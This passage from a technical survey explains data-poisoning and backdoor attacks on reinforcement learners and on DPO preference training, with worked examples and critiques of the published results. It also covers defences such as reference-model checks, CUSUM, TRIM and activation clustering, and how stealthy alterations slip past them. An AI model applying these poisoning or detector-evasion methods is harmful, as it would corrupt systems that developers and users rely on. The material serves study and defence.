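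Comparing SWAAP with the random target shows whether searching for a harmful model helps. SWAAP did more harm than the random target in ten tasks but less in push and stack-cube, where the search apparently brought no benefit, at least with the cautious settings of the main test.

Much of the gap between SWAAP and overwriting arises because the attacker chooses the harmful model without checking whether poisoned data can produce it. In one humanoid-walk test, the distance between the learner's model and the harmful one fell only from 0.15 to 0.11, about a quarter, even though the attacker poisoned 30% of the records and put little weight on stealth.

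In a humanoid-walk test with $w = 0.9$, gradient matching reduced the return to 521. Copying the harmful model's predictions directly into the poisoned records, a seemingly simpler way to close the gap, reduced it to 727. Returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 332 and 205 respectively, so this is only moderate evidence for matching.

The return fell further as more records were poisoned. With the same weight, the return in humanoid-walk was 844 with 1% of the records poisoned, 739 with 5%, 521 with 10% and 242 with 30%. Adding clean data reduced the harm, but slowly. With 500 poisoned records, the return rose from 521 to 679 when the fine-tuning set grew from 5,000 records to 25,000.

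Poisoning also did more damage when the planner looked further ahead. When planning three steps ahead, the poisoned learner had a return of 594, compared with 855 for a clean one. When planning six steps ahead, it had a return of 49, compared with 687. Errors in a world model accumulate as the planner looks further ahead, which would explain the larger drop, though Hu, Sun and Zheng do not single out this result.

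The attack was also tested on other learners in small experiments. On DINO-WM, a world model that works from images, poisoning reduced the success rate in a pushing task from 92% to 77%, while overwriting the model reduced it to 72%. In a test of transfer, the attacker knew only a world model trained on soccer, while the learner used a different model trained on many tasks. The learner's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 in soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 in push. These results are more encouraging for an attacker than the Breakout result, but the standard deviations, which ranged from 382 to 692, were larger than either drop.

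### Following a critic in a fixed dataset

Attackers of offline learners have used gradients in an even simpler way. They train a Q-network, or *critic*, on the dataset and use it to decide which records to alter and in which direction, without predicting the learned policy or matching the learner's gradient to that of an explicit goal.

These attacks rely on the *temporal-difference error* (TD error) $\delta$, the term in square brackets in the Q-learning update. Each record contributes $-\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$ to the training gradient of the Q-network. Records with large TD errors therefore tend to change the parameters more, which makes them good targets for poisoning.

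Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this to divide a total amount of change among the records. Earlier attacks of this kind gave every chosen record the same limit. If record $i$ has a TD error of $\delta_i$ and the attacker changes it by $\epsilon_i$, their method maximises

$$\sum_i |\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \epsilon_i^2 \le C .$$

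The solution makes each change proportional to the size of the record's TD error. If two records have TD errors of 3 and 1, and $C = 10$, the best changes are 3 and 1. Multiplying each change by its record's TD error and adding the results gives 10, compared with 8.94 for equal changes of 2.24. The attacker then moves each record in the direction that increases its TD error fastest.

This allocation is optimal for that sum, but the sum only roughly approximates the damage. It omits the inverse Hessian, which determines how a change in the gradient affects the trained parameters, and it assumes that $\nabla_\theta Q$ has a similar length for all records. It also leaves out the learner's return, which matters because a large disturbance to the Q-network may not make the policy worse.

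The attack was still effective in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, against four offline algorithms designed to avoid relying on actions that the data do not cover. In the most damaging setting, the return fell from 3,718 to 681 for CQL and from 1,779 to 1,197 for IQL, the most resistant of the four.

In Qiu, Zhao and Li's table, global allocation did the most harm in 27 of the 28 rows. The exception is one of the seven settings for CQL, where the older method with equal limits did more harm, and the learner earned 859 compared with 924 under global allocation. This contradicts their statement that global allocation beat equal limits in every configuration. The results are averages over five seeds without error bars, so the exception could be noise, but so could some of the narrower wins.

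The table also casts some doubt on targeting the records with the largest TD errors. In three of the seven IQL settings, attacking randomly chosen records under the same limits did more damage. The abstract and introduction describe broader tests, but the results cover only Walker2d.

In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a similar critic to plant a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the learner sees a trigger. They poison the 5% of records with the largest TD errors. In each record, they set one feature of the state to an unusually high but valid value as the trigger, shift the recorded action towards one that the critic rates poorly, and attach a high reward. The attacker needs its own critic but not the learner's parameters.

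In Walker2d, the poisoned CQL learner earned 3,430 without the trigger, 3,166 when the trigger appeared every 20 steps, and 452 when it appeared every 10. With randomly chosen records, it still earned 2,972 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. The effect therefore depended heavily on both the choice of records and how often the trigger appeared.

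## Attacks that use no gradient through the update

An attacker can also work without computing or estimating the derivative of the update. The attacker can train a second reinforcement learner to find, by trial and error, which changes work. Another method is to assume that the learner under attack will do well in whatever environment it seems to face, and to distort that environment. If the attacker can only flip preference labels, the attack is a search over combinations of flips.

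### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Poisoning an online learner is a sequential decision problem, because each altered reward changes the learner that the attacker faces next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave the problem to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their victim is a Q-learner with a table of values $Q_t$. At each step the attacker observes the *attack state*

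$$\xi_t = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t, Q_t)$$

and adds a change $\delta_t$ to the reward, with $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$. The learner updates its table and acts again, which produces the next attack state. The argmax causes no difficulty, because the learner's update is now part of the attacker's environment, and a reinforcement learner does not need to differentiate its environment.

The attacker wants the learner's table to disagree with the target policy on as few steps as possible. This count changes only when the learner's preferred action changes, so Zhang and colleagues train the attacker on the gap in estimated value between the best unwanted action and the best target action, plus a margin. In the earlier example, where the learner moves its estimates halfway towards each new reward, the first of the two false reports narrows this gap from 0.2 to 0.05 without changing the policy.

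An attack that uses $Q_t$ is *adaptive*. A *non-adaptive* attack depends only on the current transition, so the learner in effect trains on a fixed false reward function.

### How large the changes must be

Zhang and colleagues derived limits on $\Delta$ for both kinds of attack. Raising every reward by $\Delta$ forever raises every Q value by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. They prove that no attack can push the values further than this in the long run, if the learner keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks suitably. The attacker can therefore close a gap between two actions of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, by lowering one value and raising the other. For a target policy with one action per state, the thresholds are

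$$\Delta_1 = \tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_2 = \tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\max_s\big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big], \qquad \Delta_3 = \tfrac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_2 .$$

Below $\Delta_1$, the learner ends with the correct policy despite the attack. Below $\Delta_2$, the attacker cannot make the learner keep the whole target policy, though the attack may still disturb the learner. Above $\Delta_3$, a non-adaptive attack succeeds. The attacker raises the Q values of target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, lowers the others by the same amount, and computes the rewards from the Bellman equation.

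In the two-state example, where staying has a Q value of 10 and moving has 9, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are both 0.05 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.95. The upper threshold, $\Delta_3$, is nearly twice what the attacker needs, because changing each reward by 0.5 makes the two equal. The theorems leave open whether an adaptive attacker could succeed if reward changes were limited to somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5. This range widens for learners that give future rewards more weight, because $\Delta_3$ is 19 times $\Delta_2$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 times when $\gamma = 0.99$.

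### Why watching the learner saves time

The main test environment is a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of $-0.1$, and reaching the goal gives a reward of $1$. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall in the leftmost state and move right everywhere else. Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are 0.0069 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132.

With $\Delta = 0.2$, the hand-built non-adaptive attack left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. The target policy itself causes the delay, because a learner that already prefers to go right seldom visits the leftmost state, where it has yet to learn the target action. It steps left only when it explores at random, with a probability of 0.05 per step. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, each extra state in the chain makes the wait roughly 20 times as long.

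The *Fast Adaptive Attack* steers the learner to each target state in turn, from the farthest to the nearest. For each one, it teaches a temporary policy that leads there, then teaches the attacker's chosen action in that state. At each step, it computes the reward that makes the value of the latest action just higher or just lower than the values of the alternatives. For example, if the two-state learner has converged with a learning rate of 0.9 and stays in A, lowering that step's reward by 1.22 reduces the value of staying from 10 to 8.9, below the 9 for moving. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same flip would take a change of 11, so the method needs a generous limit on reward changes. The printed formula has the wrong sign on the margin for unwanted actions and would leave their values slightly above those of the alternatives.

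On the chain with $\Delta = 1$, this attack needed 30.4 steps. The two figures come from different limits, but a further test covered limits from 0.1 to 1. The best non-adaptive attack improved little as the limit rose, while the best adaptive one needed 13 steps at a limit of 1 and lost its advantage at 0.1. Both kinds still worked at 0.1, which is below $\Delta_3$. As the chain grew to 12 states, with $\Delta = 2$, the time rose exponentially for non-adaptive attacks and linearly for adaptive ones. The general proof of fast growth requires few target states, because each additional one can multiply part of the bound by 20 if the learner has two actions and explores 10% of the time.

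These counts measure how many steps the learner spends off target, not how many rewards the attacker alters. The objective does not penalize poisoning, and the attacker may have to continue indefinitely. If the two-state learner above tries staying again and receives its true reward, the value of staying returns to 9.08 and the attacker must intervene again.

The reinforcement learning part of the method was weaker than the hand-built part. Zhang and colleagues trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, for five million steps. Starting from scratch, it did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests, apparently because it failed to find the rarely visited target states. Starting from the Fast Adaptive Attack, it did better than that attack alone and in one grid task cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500.

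The size of the learner's state is a further obstacle. A tabular learner on a grid of 100 cells with four actions has a table of 400 values, but a deep Q-network's learning state includes all its weights and its stored experience. To attack such a network in CartPole, Zhang and colleagues froze every layer except the last. Their attack ruined a well-trained learner much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward, which already makes the reward for keeping the pole upright slightly negative. The attack also requires knowledge of the environment, but VA2C-P, the attack of Sun and colleagues, does not.

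In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021) and *Spiking Pitch Black* (2022), Hang Xu and colleagues trained an attacker to change the environment's dynamics. The attacker makes a small change, lets the learner train in the changed environment for a while, and receives a higher score the closer the learner's policy comes to the target. In the later paper, the attacker has no knowledge of the environment or the learner, so it has no Q-table to observe. Instead, an encoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers, infers a substitute for the Q-table from the learner's behaviour. Such an encoder can detect only changes that affect behaviour, so it would miss the effect of the first of the two reports in the halfway example, which changed the learner's estimates but none of its actions.

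### Exploiting a competent learner

An attacker does not need to observe a learner's internal state if the learner reliably finds the best policy in whatever environment it experiences. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds an attack called U2 on this assumption. The attacker starts without knowing the rewards, the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm, but must know the states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the noise level of the rewards. U2 targets many learners that train one after another in the same environment, like personal assistants that each adapt to their own user.

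U2 uses the first learners to explore the environment. It replaces every reward they receive with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip regardless of what they do. All actions are then equally good, but a competent learner must try each one many times to find this out, since any of them might be slightly better. The attacker records where the actions lead and what the true rewards were, then works out which environments are consistent with the data.

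It then attacks the remaining learners by subtracting a penalty whenever they depart from the target policy:

$$\hat\Delta(s,a) = \Big[Q_{\text{high}}(s,a) - V_{\text{low}}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}\Big]_+ .$$

$Q$ and $V$ are the values of the target policy, and the subscripts mark the highest and lowest values across all environments consistent with the data. The last term adds a safety margin, which is larger for states that a learner would rarely visit if it deviated from the target policy. Like the restricted attack described earlier, this attack does not change the rewards for target actions.

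In the two-state example with "always move" as the target, an attacker that knows the environment must penalize staying by 1 plus the margin. If the attacker knows the transitions but knows each reward only to within 0.2, always moving could be worth anything between $-2$ and 2. Then $V_{\text{low}} = -2$ and $Q_{\text{high}} = 1.2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3$, so the penalty rises to 5. A penalty of 1.4 would be enough in every case, because the two extremes cannot occur in the same environment.

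Such caution makes exploration long. In the two-state environment with 1,000 learners, a noise level of 1, a failure parameter of 0.05, and a penalty allowed to exceed the ideal one by 1, the stopping rule requires nearly 15 million observations of every action in every state. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the number of scouts grows only logarithmically with the total number of learners, so the average cost of exploration still approaches zero as more learners follow. The remaining cost is close to that of an attacker that knew the environment from the start.

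The proof also requires the learners to be very accurate. With 100 states and two actions, each learner must come within about 0.0035 of the best possible return, with a failure probability below 0.07%. Algorithms with theoretical guarantees can meet such conditions in small environments if they train long enough, but PPO with a neural network has no comparable guarantee. The main text has no experiments. A real operator might well notice that a system's rewards had become random. The method also relies on penalising each action separately. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that some target policies cannot be achieved when rewards are linear in shared features.

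### Penalties chosen at random

Xu and colleagues dropped the exploration phase and the target policy. Their attacker only wants the learner to do badly, and it knows only the possible states and actions. They assume that after $T$ steps in any fixed environment, the learner has very probably found a near-optimal policy and has mostly taken near-optimal actions. The attacker can then invent a false reward function and expect the learner to optimise it.

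The best policy under a good false reward function does badly in the real environment. The function also matches the true rewards for that policy's actions, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward once the learner has settled on that policy. Flipping the sign of every reward also makes a bad policy look best, but the false rewards don't match the true ones for that policy's actions. In Hopper, this attack used up a budget of 1% of the training steps and lowered one learner's return only from 3,502 to 3,157.

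The *action evasion* attack draws a random policy and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the learner takes an action close to the one that policy would choose. *Action inducing* also draws a random policy but penalises every action that differs from the policy's choice. (The printed definition gives this penalty the wrong sign.) In a maze with 20 unavoidable crossroads and four directions at each, action evasion forbids one random direction per crossroads, which leaves the route to the exit open with a probability of $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. In an open field, the learner could reach its goal without the forbidden moves, so action inducing should do more harm than action evasion.

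Small environments show how much the damage from an attack depends on luck. With two states and two actions, there are only four policies to forbid. Forbidding "always stay" makes the learner move forever and earn nothing. Forbidding "always move" does no harm, and forbidding either of the two mixed policies deprives the learner of at most one reward.

Action evasion also tends to need fewer interventions. If a learner with four actions explores at random 10% of the time, it takes a forbidden action on 2.5% of steps when one action is forbidden and on 7.5% when three are.

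Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on six deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and two forms of deep Q-learning, in eight environments. The table gives returns for two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, in Hopper. Each return is for the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs. The percentages are the share of steps the attacker could alter.

| Attack | SAC, 0.5% | SAC, 1% | SAC, 2% | TD3, 0.5% | TD3, 1% | TD3, 2% |
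|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| Action inducing | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| Action evasion | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |

Without an attack, SAC reached 3,496 and TD3 reached 3,502. Action evasion therefore ruined the performance of both learners by altering 2% of their rewards, and 1% was enough for TD3. Action inducing did less harm with the larger budget than with the smaller one, probably because results varied widely between runs. Action evasion did more damage to a learner in HalfCheetah, while action inducing was stronger against a deep Q-learner in MountainCar. Both attacks failed against a deep Q-learner in LunarLander.

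The alterations were rare but large. In Hopper each one changed a reward by 25, about seven times what a good policy earns per step. An operator who checked for unusual rewards could find these alterations more easily than the small, widespread ones that other attacks make.

Knowing more about the task helps the attacker considerably. In Swimmer, the rule-based attack that beat VA2C-P was action evasion with a random policy, which left PPO with an average reward of 14.75. The average reward fell to 7.08 when the attack forbade the actions of a moderately good policy, and to $-2.16$ when it forbade those of an expert policy.

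### Flipping preference labels

An attacker can flip a preference label but cannot change it by a small amount. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Comparison $i$ consists of a prompt $s_i$, two answers $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and a label $o_i$, which is $+1$ if the person preferred the first answer and $-1$ otherwise. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses *log-linear* policies, for which $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\psi(s,a)\cdot\theta)$ with a fixed list of features $\psi$.

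DPO compares how much more likely each answer has become than under a reference policy with parameters $\theta_\mu$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the normalising constants cancel and the loss for one comparison is

$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\log\sigma(o_i z_i), \qquad z_i = \beta\, d_i\cdot(\theta-\theta_\mu), \qquad d_i = \psi(s_i,a_i)-\psi(s_i,a_i'),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The gradient is $-o_i\beta\,\sigma(-o_i z_i)\,d_i$. Flipping the label turns it into $+o_i\beta\,\sigma(o_i z_i)\,d_i$. The difference between the two is

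$$o_i\beta\,\big[\sigma(o_i z_i)+\sigma(-o_i z_i)\big]\,d_i = o_i\beta\, d_i,$$

because $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=1$. The parameters $\theta$ have dropped out. With one feature and $d_i = \beta = o_i = 1$, a flip changes the gradient from $-0.5$ to $+0.5$ at the reference parameters, and from $-0.12$ to $+0.88$ when $\theta$ is 2 higher. The shift is 1 in both cases.

The attacker can therefore compute the effect of each flip once. Let $v_i = o_i\beta d_i$ be the columns of a matrix $V$, let $x_i$ be 1 for a flipped label and 0 otherwise, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target parameters $\theta^\dagger$. After the flips, the gradient there is $g^\dagger + Vx$. The full loss includes a penalty on the distance from $\theta_\mu$ that makes it strongly convex, so training ends at $\theta^\dagger$ exactly when this gradient is zero. The attacker's problem becomes

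$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad Vx = -g^\dagger .$$

Suppose eight of ten people prefer the first of two answers, and the attacker wants a policy that is indifferent between them, like the reference policy. With $\beta$ and $d_i$ equal to 1, $g^\dagger$ is $-8\times0.5+2\times0.5=-3$. Flipping one of the eight majority labels adds 1, so three flips bring it to zero and leave five votes on each side. A target of 55% for the first answer would require about two and a half flips, so no set of flips can reach it exactly. If the flips leave a small gradient of length $\varepsilon$, the trained parameters lie within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target, where $m$ measures the curvature of the loss.

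### Choosing which labels to flip

Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, so the attack uses two approximate methods. One of them, *Binary Matching Pursuit Attack* (BMP-A), greedily flips the label whose shift best aligns with the remainder of $-g^\dagger$, subtracts that shift, and repeats. The published rule ignores the sign of the overlap, so it can choose a flip that shifts the gradient in the wrong direction. In the vote example, all ten labels tie, and flipping one of the two minority votes would raise the remainder from 3 to 4. Ranking labels by signed overlap would prevent this.

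*Binary-Aware Lattice Attack* (BAL-A) first allows each label to count any whole number of times. It looks for the combination nearest to $-g^\dagger$ using standard algorithms for lattices, the grids formed by whole-number combinations of vectors. A penalty $M$ discourages using any label more than once. If $M$ is too large, the method flips too few labels. No single value of $M$ works for every dataset.

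BMP-A provably finds the right flips if their shifts point in sufficiently different directions. The same geometry can also rule out an attack, because a small number of flips may be unable to cancel $g^\dagger$ when their shifts are weak or point in different directions. In the vote example, one of the paper's conditions proves that two flips cannot succeed. This is the strongest possible bound, since three flips can.

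The experiments used comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with text features from a small frozen language model. In a test with 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven flips, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds. On 401 comparisons with ten flips to find, BMP-A did better on a subset chosen so that the shifts overlapped less.

Each trial computed its target from a hidden set of flips, so a solution always existed. An attacker who starts from a desired policy has no guarantee that any set of flips will produce it. Retraining on the seven flipped labels moved the policy 0.224 from the clean one. The paper contrasts this with a distance of 0.012 between policies trained on the recovered flips and on the true flips. The 0.012 figure comes from other runs and hardly changed even when BAL-A chose mostly wrong labels, so it is poor evidence that finding the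 right labels matters.

For a neural network, a flip shifts the gradient by $o_i\beta$ times the difference between the scores of the two answers (the gradients of their log-probabilities), and these scores change as the network trains. The attacker can still make the gradient zero at the target, but training may end elsewhere. If the developer fits a linear reward model and then runs reinforcement learning on it, a flip again has a constant effect on the reward model's gradient. But in the reinforcement learning stage, the attacker again faces the original difficulty of predicting an update.

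### Knowledge, interactions and guarantees

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Preparation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker, Zhang and colleagues | environment, algorithm, current Q-table | five million training steps | none |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, Zhang and colleagues | the same | planning only | fast if target states are few and the limit on changes is high |
| U2, Rakhsha and colleagues | states, actions, discount factor, starting states, noise level | a series of scout learners | cost close to that of a fully informed attacker |
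| Action evasion and inducing, Xu and colleagues | states and actions | none | bounds on return and altered steps, if the penalty is large enough |
| Label flips against DPO | features, labels, reference policy, loss settings | none | exact for log-linear policies if a suitable set of flips exists |

Action evasion and action inducing have the best experimental record against deep learners, but an attacker cannot check whether their guarantee applies, because the penalty must outweigh differences in return between policies the attacker has never seen. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues set the penalty using the best and worst returns in each task, some of which they estimated from trained learners. An attacker without that information would have to guess, and a penalty that is too small has little effect on the learner.

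## Detecting and filtering poisoned experience

A simple range check on incoming rewards could catch large alterations, such as those of the action evasion attack, but smaller changes need finer tests. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* applied such tests to its own attack, SWAAP, before, during and after training. SWAAP alters recorded next states so that a planning learner acquires a harmful world model.

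### Comparing new data with a trusted model

A defender who already has a good world model $P_{\text{ref}}$ can predict the next state for each new transition and measure how far the recorded state is from the prediction:

$$e_i = \lVert \check s'_i - P_{\text{ref}}(s_i, a_i)\rVert .$$

The defense rejects transitions whose error against a reference model exceeds a threshold. In the SWAAP tests, the reference was the learner's clean model from before fine-tuning. The defender has to trust that nobody poisoned that model. The model must also be accurate in the situations that the new data cover, but people often fine-tune a model on situations where it is inaccurate. Clean data from a robot with a worn joint, for example, could have errors as large as those of poisoned data.

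This check cannot find alterations about as large as the model's own errors, and SWAAP is designed to keep its alterations near that size. Suppose the reference model misses the true next state by 1 unit and the attacker moves the recorded state by 1 unit. The measured error is between 0 and 2, depending on the direction of the move. In a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, which would give an error of about 1.41. Some alterations bring a record closer to the prediction, and no upper threshold on the error can catch those. The check also misses false rewards unless the defender has a trusted model of the rewards too.

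In the dog-run task, the average error of the fine-tuning data, relative to the size of the predicted state, was 0.051 before poisoning and 0.052 after. In cheetah-run it rose from 0.028 to 0.034. These averages cover the whole dataset, but SWAAP altered only a tenth of it, so the error of the altered cheetah-run records must have risen by about 0.06, twice the clean average. Testing records individually might therefore work better in cheetah-run than these averages suggest, although the rise in the average is no larger than the variation between seeds.

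Data stored as whole trajectories allow a simpler check that needs no model. Each intermediate state appears twice, as the next state of one transition and the current state of the following one, so an attacker who changes only one copy leaves a mismatch. Hu, Sun and Zheng therefore tested a version of SWAAP that changes both copies. With 5% of transitions selected for poisoning, it reduced the return in humanoid-walk from 868 to 784. The data's average error was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for clean data in the main test, so changing both copies made the attack somewhat easier to detect.

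### Adding up small anomalies

A defender can also look for many small errors in a row. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total along each trajectory:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - m - \kappa).$$

Here $x_t$ is the reference model's error at step $t$, $m$ is the median error on clean trajectories, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The trajectory's score is the highest total reached. The defender has to trust both the reference model and the clean trajectories used to set $m$, $\kappa$ and the alarm threshold.

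Suppose $m = 0.30$ and $\kappa = 0.05$. An error of 0.40 adds 0.05 to the total, so ten such records in a row raise it to 0.50, even if each would pass a test on its own. But if only every tenth record has an error of 0.40 and the others have errors of 0.30, the total returns to zero after each one. CUSUM is therefore poor at detecting small alterations that the attacker spreads out.

The table shows how well the detector performed against SWAAP. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stealth weight sets how strongly the attacker tries to keep its alterations close to normal error.

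| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The test on Push, a manipulation task, used 50 poisoned and 50 clean trajectories. Against the careless attack, CUSUM flagged 20 poisoned trajectories and 3 clean ones. It missed most of the poison, but a defender who expects about three alarms and sees 20 has enough reason to reject the whole batch. Against the stealthy attack, it flagged 4 poisoned trajectories and 3 clean ones, which is too small a difference to help the defender. The humanoid-walk test used only ten trajectories of each kind. With so few, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.13 under chance, so even 0.665 is weak evidence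 that the detector worked.

Stealthier attacks tend to do less damage. At a weight of 0.9, SWAAP lowered the return in push by only 8%, and lower weights generally did more harm across the tasks. A detector that forces attackers to be this cautious may limit the damage even if it never catches them. However, SWAAP was not designed specifically to evade CUSUM, and an attacker who knew about the detector could also space out its alterations.

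### Discarding the samples that fit worst

Some filters work during training. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced *TRIM* for linear regression. TRIM fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. It needs no trusted model, but the defender must know how many points are poisoned, and most points must be clean.

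TRIM has a limited guarantee. If an attacker adds 25 points to 100 clean ones, the best possible trimmed model fits a subset of 75 clean points with a mean squared error at most 1.33 times the loss of clean training. The guarantee does not cover the other 25 clean points, and the algorithm may not find that model. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that a wrong estimate of the number of poisoned points increases the error on new data, because too low an estimate leaves poison in the data and too high an estimate removes useful clean points.

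Hu, Sun and Zheng tested a variant that ranks transitions by their error under the reference model and discards the worst fifth. If the reference model stays fixed, the ranking never changes, so this variant has the same blind spot as screening before training. In humanoid-walk, trimming lowered the poisoned learner's return from 521 to 183. When the attacker copied the harmful model's predictions into the data, trimming lowered the return from 727 to 599.

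They conjecture that the poisoned transitions cause TRIM to remove clean ones. That alone would not explain such a large drop. If TRIM discarded 1,000 of the 5,000 transitions and all of them were clean, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. In their separate test of different poisoned shares, the return was 317 at 20%, which suggests a return of about 470 at 12.5%. Perhaps the discarded clean transitions were especially valuable, since a model learns most from the transitions it predicts worst. Chance may also have contributed, because the returns had standard deviations of 332 and 356 across episodes.

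Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' regression attack shows that poison can pass such filters even when the attacker does not know which one the defender uses. Their attacker maximises the model's error, minus a penalty for detectability. For a single point at a distance $d$ from the clean regression line, the penalty is proportional to

$$(d^2 - \sigma^2)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical distance of clean points from the line. It is zero at $d = \sigma$, and at $2\sigma$ it is nine times as large as on the line itself. The attack therefore favours points that are about as far off as ordinary noise but still pull the line in a harmful direction.

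Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM and two other robust methods, Huber regression and SEVER, on four datasets. When the attacker put most weight on stealth, most of these defences left linear models with larger errors than no defence. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number. This is likely because so many poisoned points shift the model towards them that clean points have errors just as large.

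Their own filter, *BayesClean*, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects points outside a band around those predictions. Poison that disagrees with the clean data widens the band, so the filter is less likely to reject clean points. It needs neither a trusted dataset nor an estimate of how much data is poisoned. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. These tests did not involve reinforcement learning, but they are relevant to world models, which also learn by regression.

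### Raising an alarm when the loss is high

Yang and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation in 2017. Their detector records a warning whenever a training sample has a loss above a threshold. After enough warnings, it measures the network's accuracy on a separate validation set and raises an alarm if the accuracy is abnormal. Otherwise it clears the warnings and continues. The defender must trust the validation set and start with a network that already works well.

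On handwritten digits, every poisoned sample had a higher loss than every normal one. But the poisoned samples had arbitrary labels, which usually produce a high loss in a trained classifier. The test did not include poison designed to keep the loss low.

High loss is also a poor warning sign early in reinforcement learning. In the two-state example, a Q-learner that starts from zero and repeatedly stays in A makes errors of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 on unpoisoned rewards. If it moves instead and an attacker reports a reward of 1, its first error is also 1. Once the learner has converged to values of 10 for staying and 9 for moving, unpoisoned transitions produce no error and the same false reward produces an error of 1. An alarm based on loss would therefore work best on a learner that has nearly converged, and it could flag a rare but genuine reward as poison.

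### Checking the trained model

After training, the defender can compare the world model's predictions with what actually happens. The table gives the average relative error of SWAAP's data against the reference model, and of the fine-tuned world model against the environment.

| Task | Data, clean | Data, poisoned | World model, clean | World model, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog-run | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
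| humanoid-walk | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.110 |
| soccer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| push | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.171 |

The attack is much easier to detect from the model's error than from the data. In push, the error more than doubled while the data barely changed. In dog-run the error rose less, but the rise was still about 12 times the standard deviation between seeds. Hu, Sun and Zheng do not claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. They report these errors but do not test an alarm based on them, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Some of the error may also arise because a poisoned agent reaches unfamiliar states, where any model would predict badly.

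To detect poisoning from a world model's prediction errors, the defender must be able to trust its sensors and know how large the errors normally are. The defender also learns of the problem late, possibly after the agent has caused harm, though testing the model on trusted recordings before deployment would reduce that risk. The check does not detect poisoned rewards, which can ruin a policy without making the world model less accurate. It also does not apply directly to learners such as PPO and Q-learning, which do not predict the next state.

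Backdoors are even harder to detect, because the learner behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Activation clustering* and *spectral signatures* look for poisoned records by examining how the trained network represents each record internally. *BAFFLE* (2022) tested both on backdoors in offline reinforcement learning datasets. In one test, activation clustering found an average of 12.5% of the poisoned samples across nine learning algorithms. Spectral signatures found an average of 10.6% of them in one test, and in another, only 6.9% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

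### Whether a hard-to-differentiate update protects the learner

These filters miss a lot, but an update that is hard to differentiate may itself give the learner some protection. An attacker who does not know the random seed cannot reproduce PPO's shuffling and has to average over many simulated updates, and one who does not know the minibatches cannot follow the learner's exact path. Both arguments are inferences from how the algorithms work. The second is weak when the steps are small, because one pass of plain gradient steps then moves the parameters by almost the same amount whatever the order of the minibatches.

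The main experimental evidence is that Foley and colleagues' attack failed to transfer between Breakout agents. But the attack worked when they used the learner's own parameters, so PPO's update did not itself prevent it. Whatever protected the second agent, such as its different parameters and experience, would also help protect a learner with a fully differentiable update.

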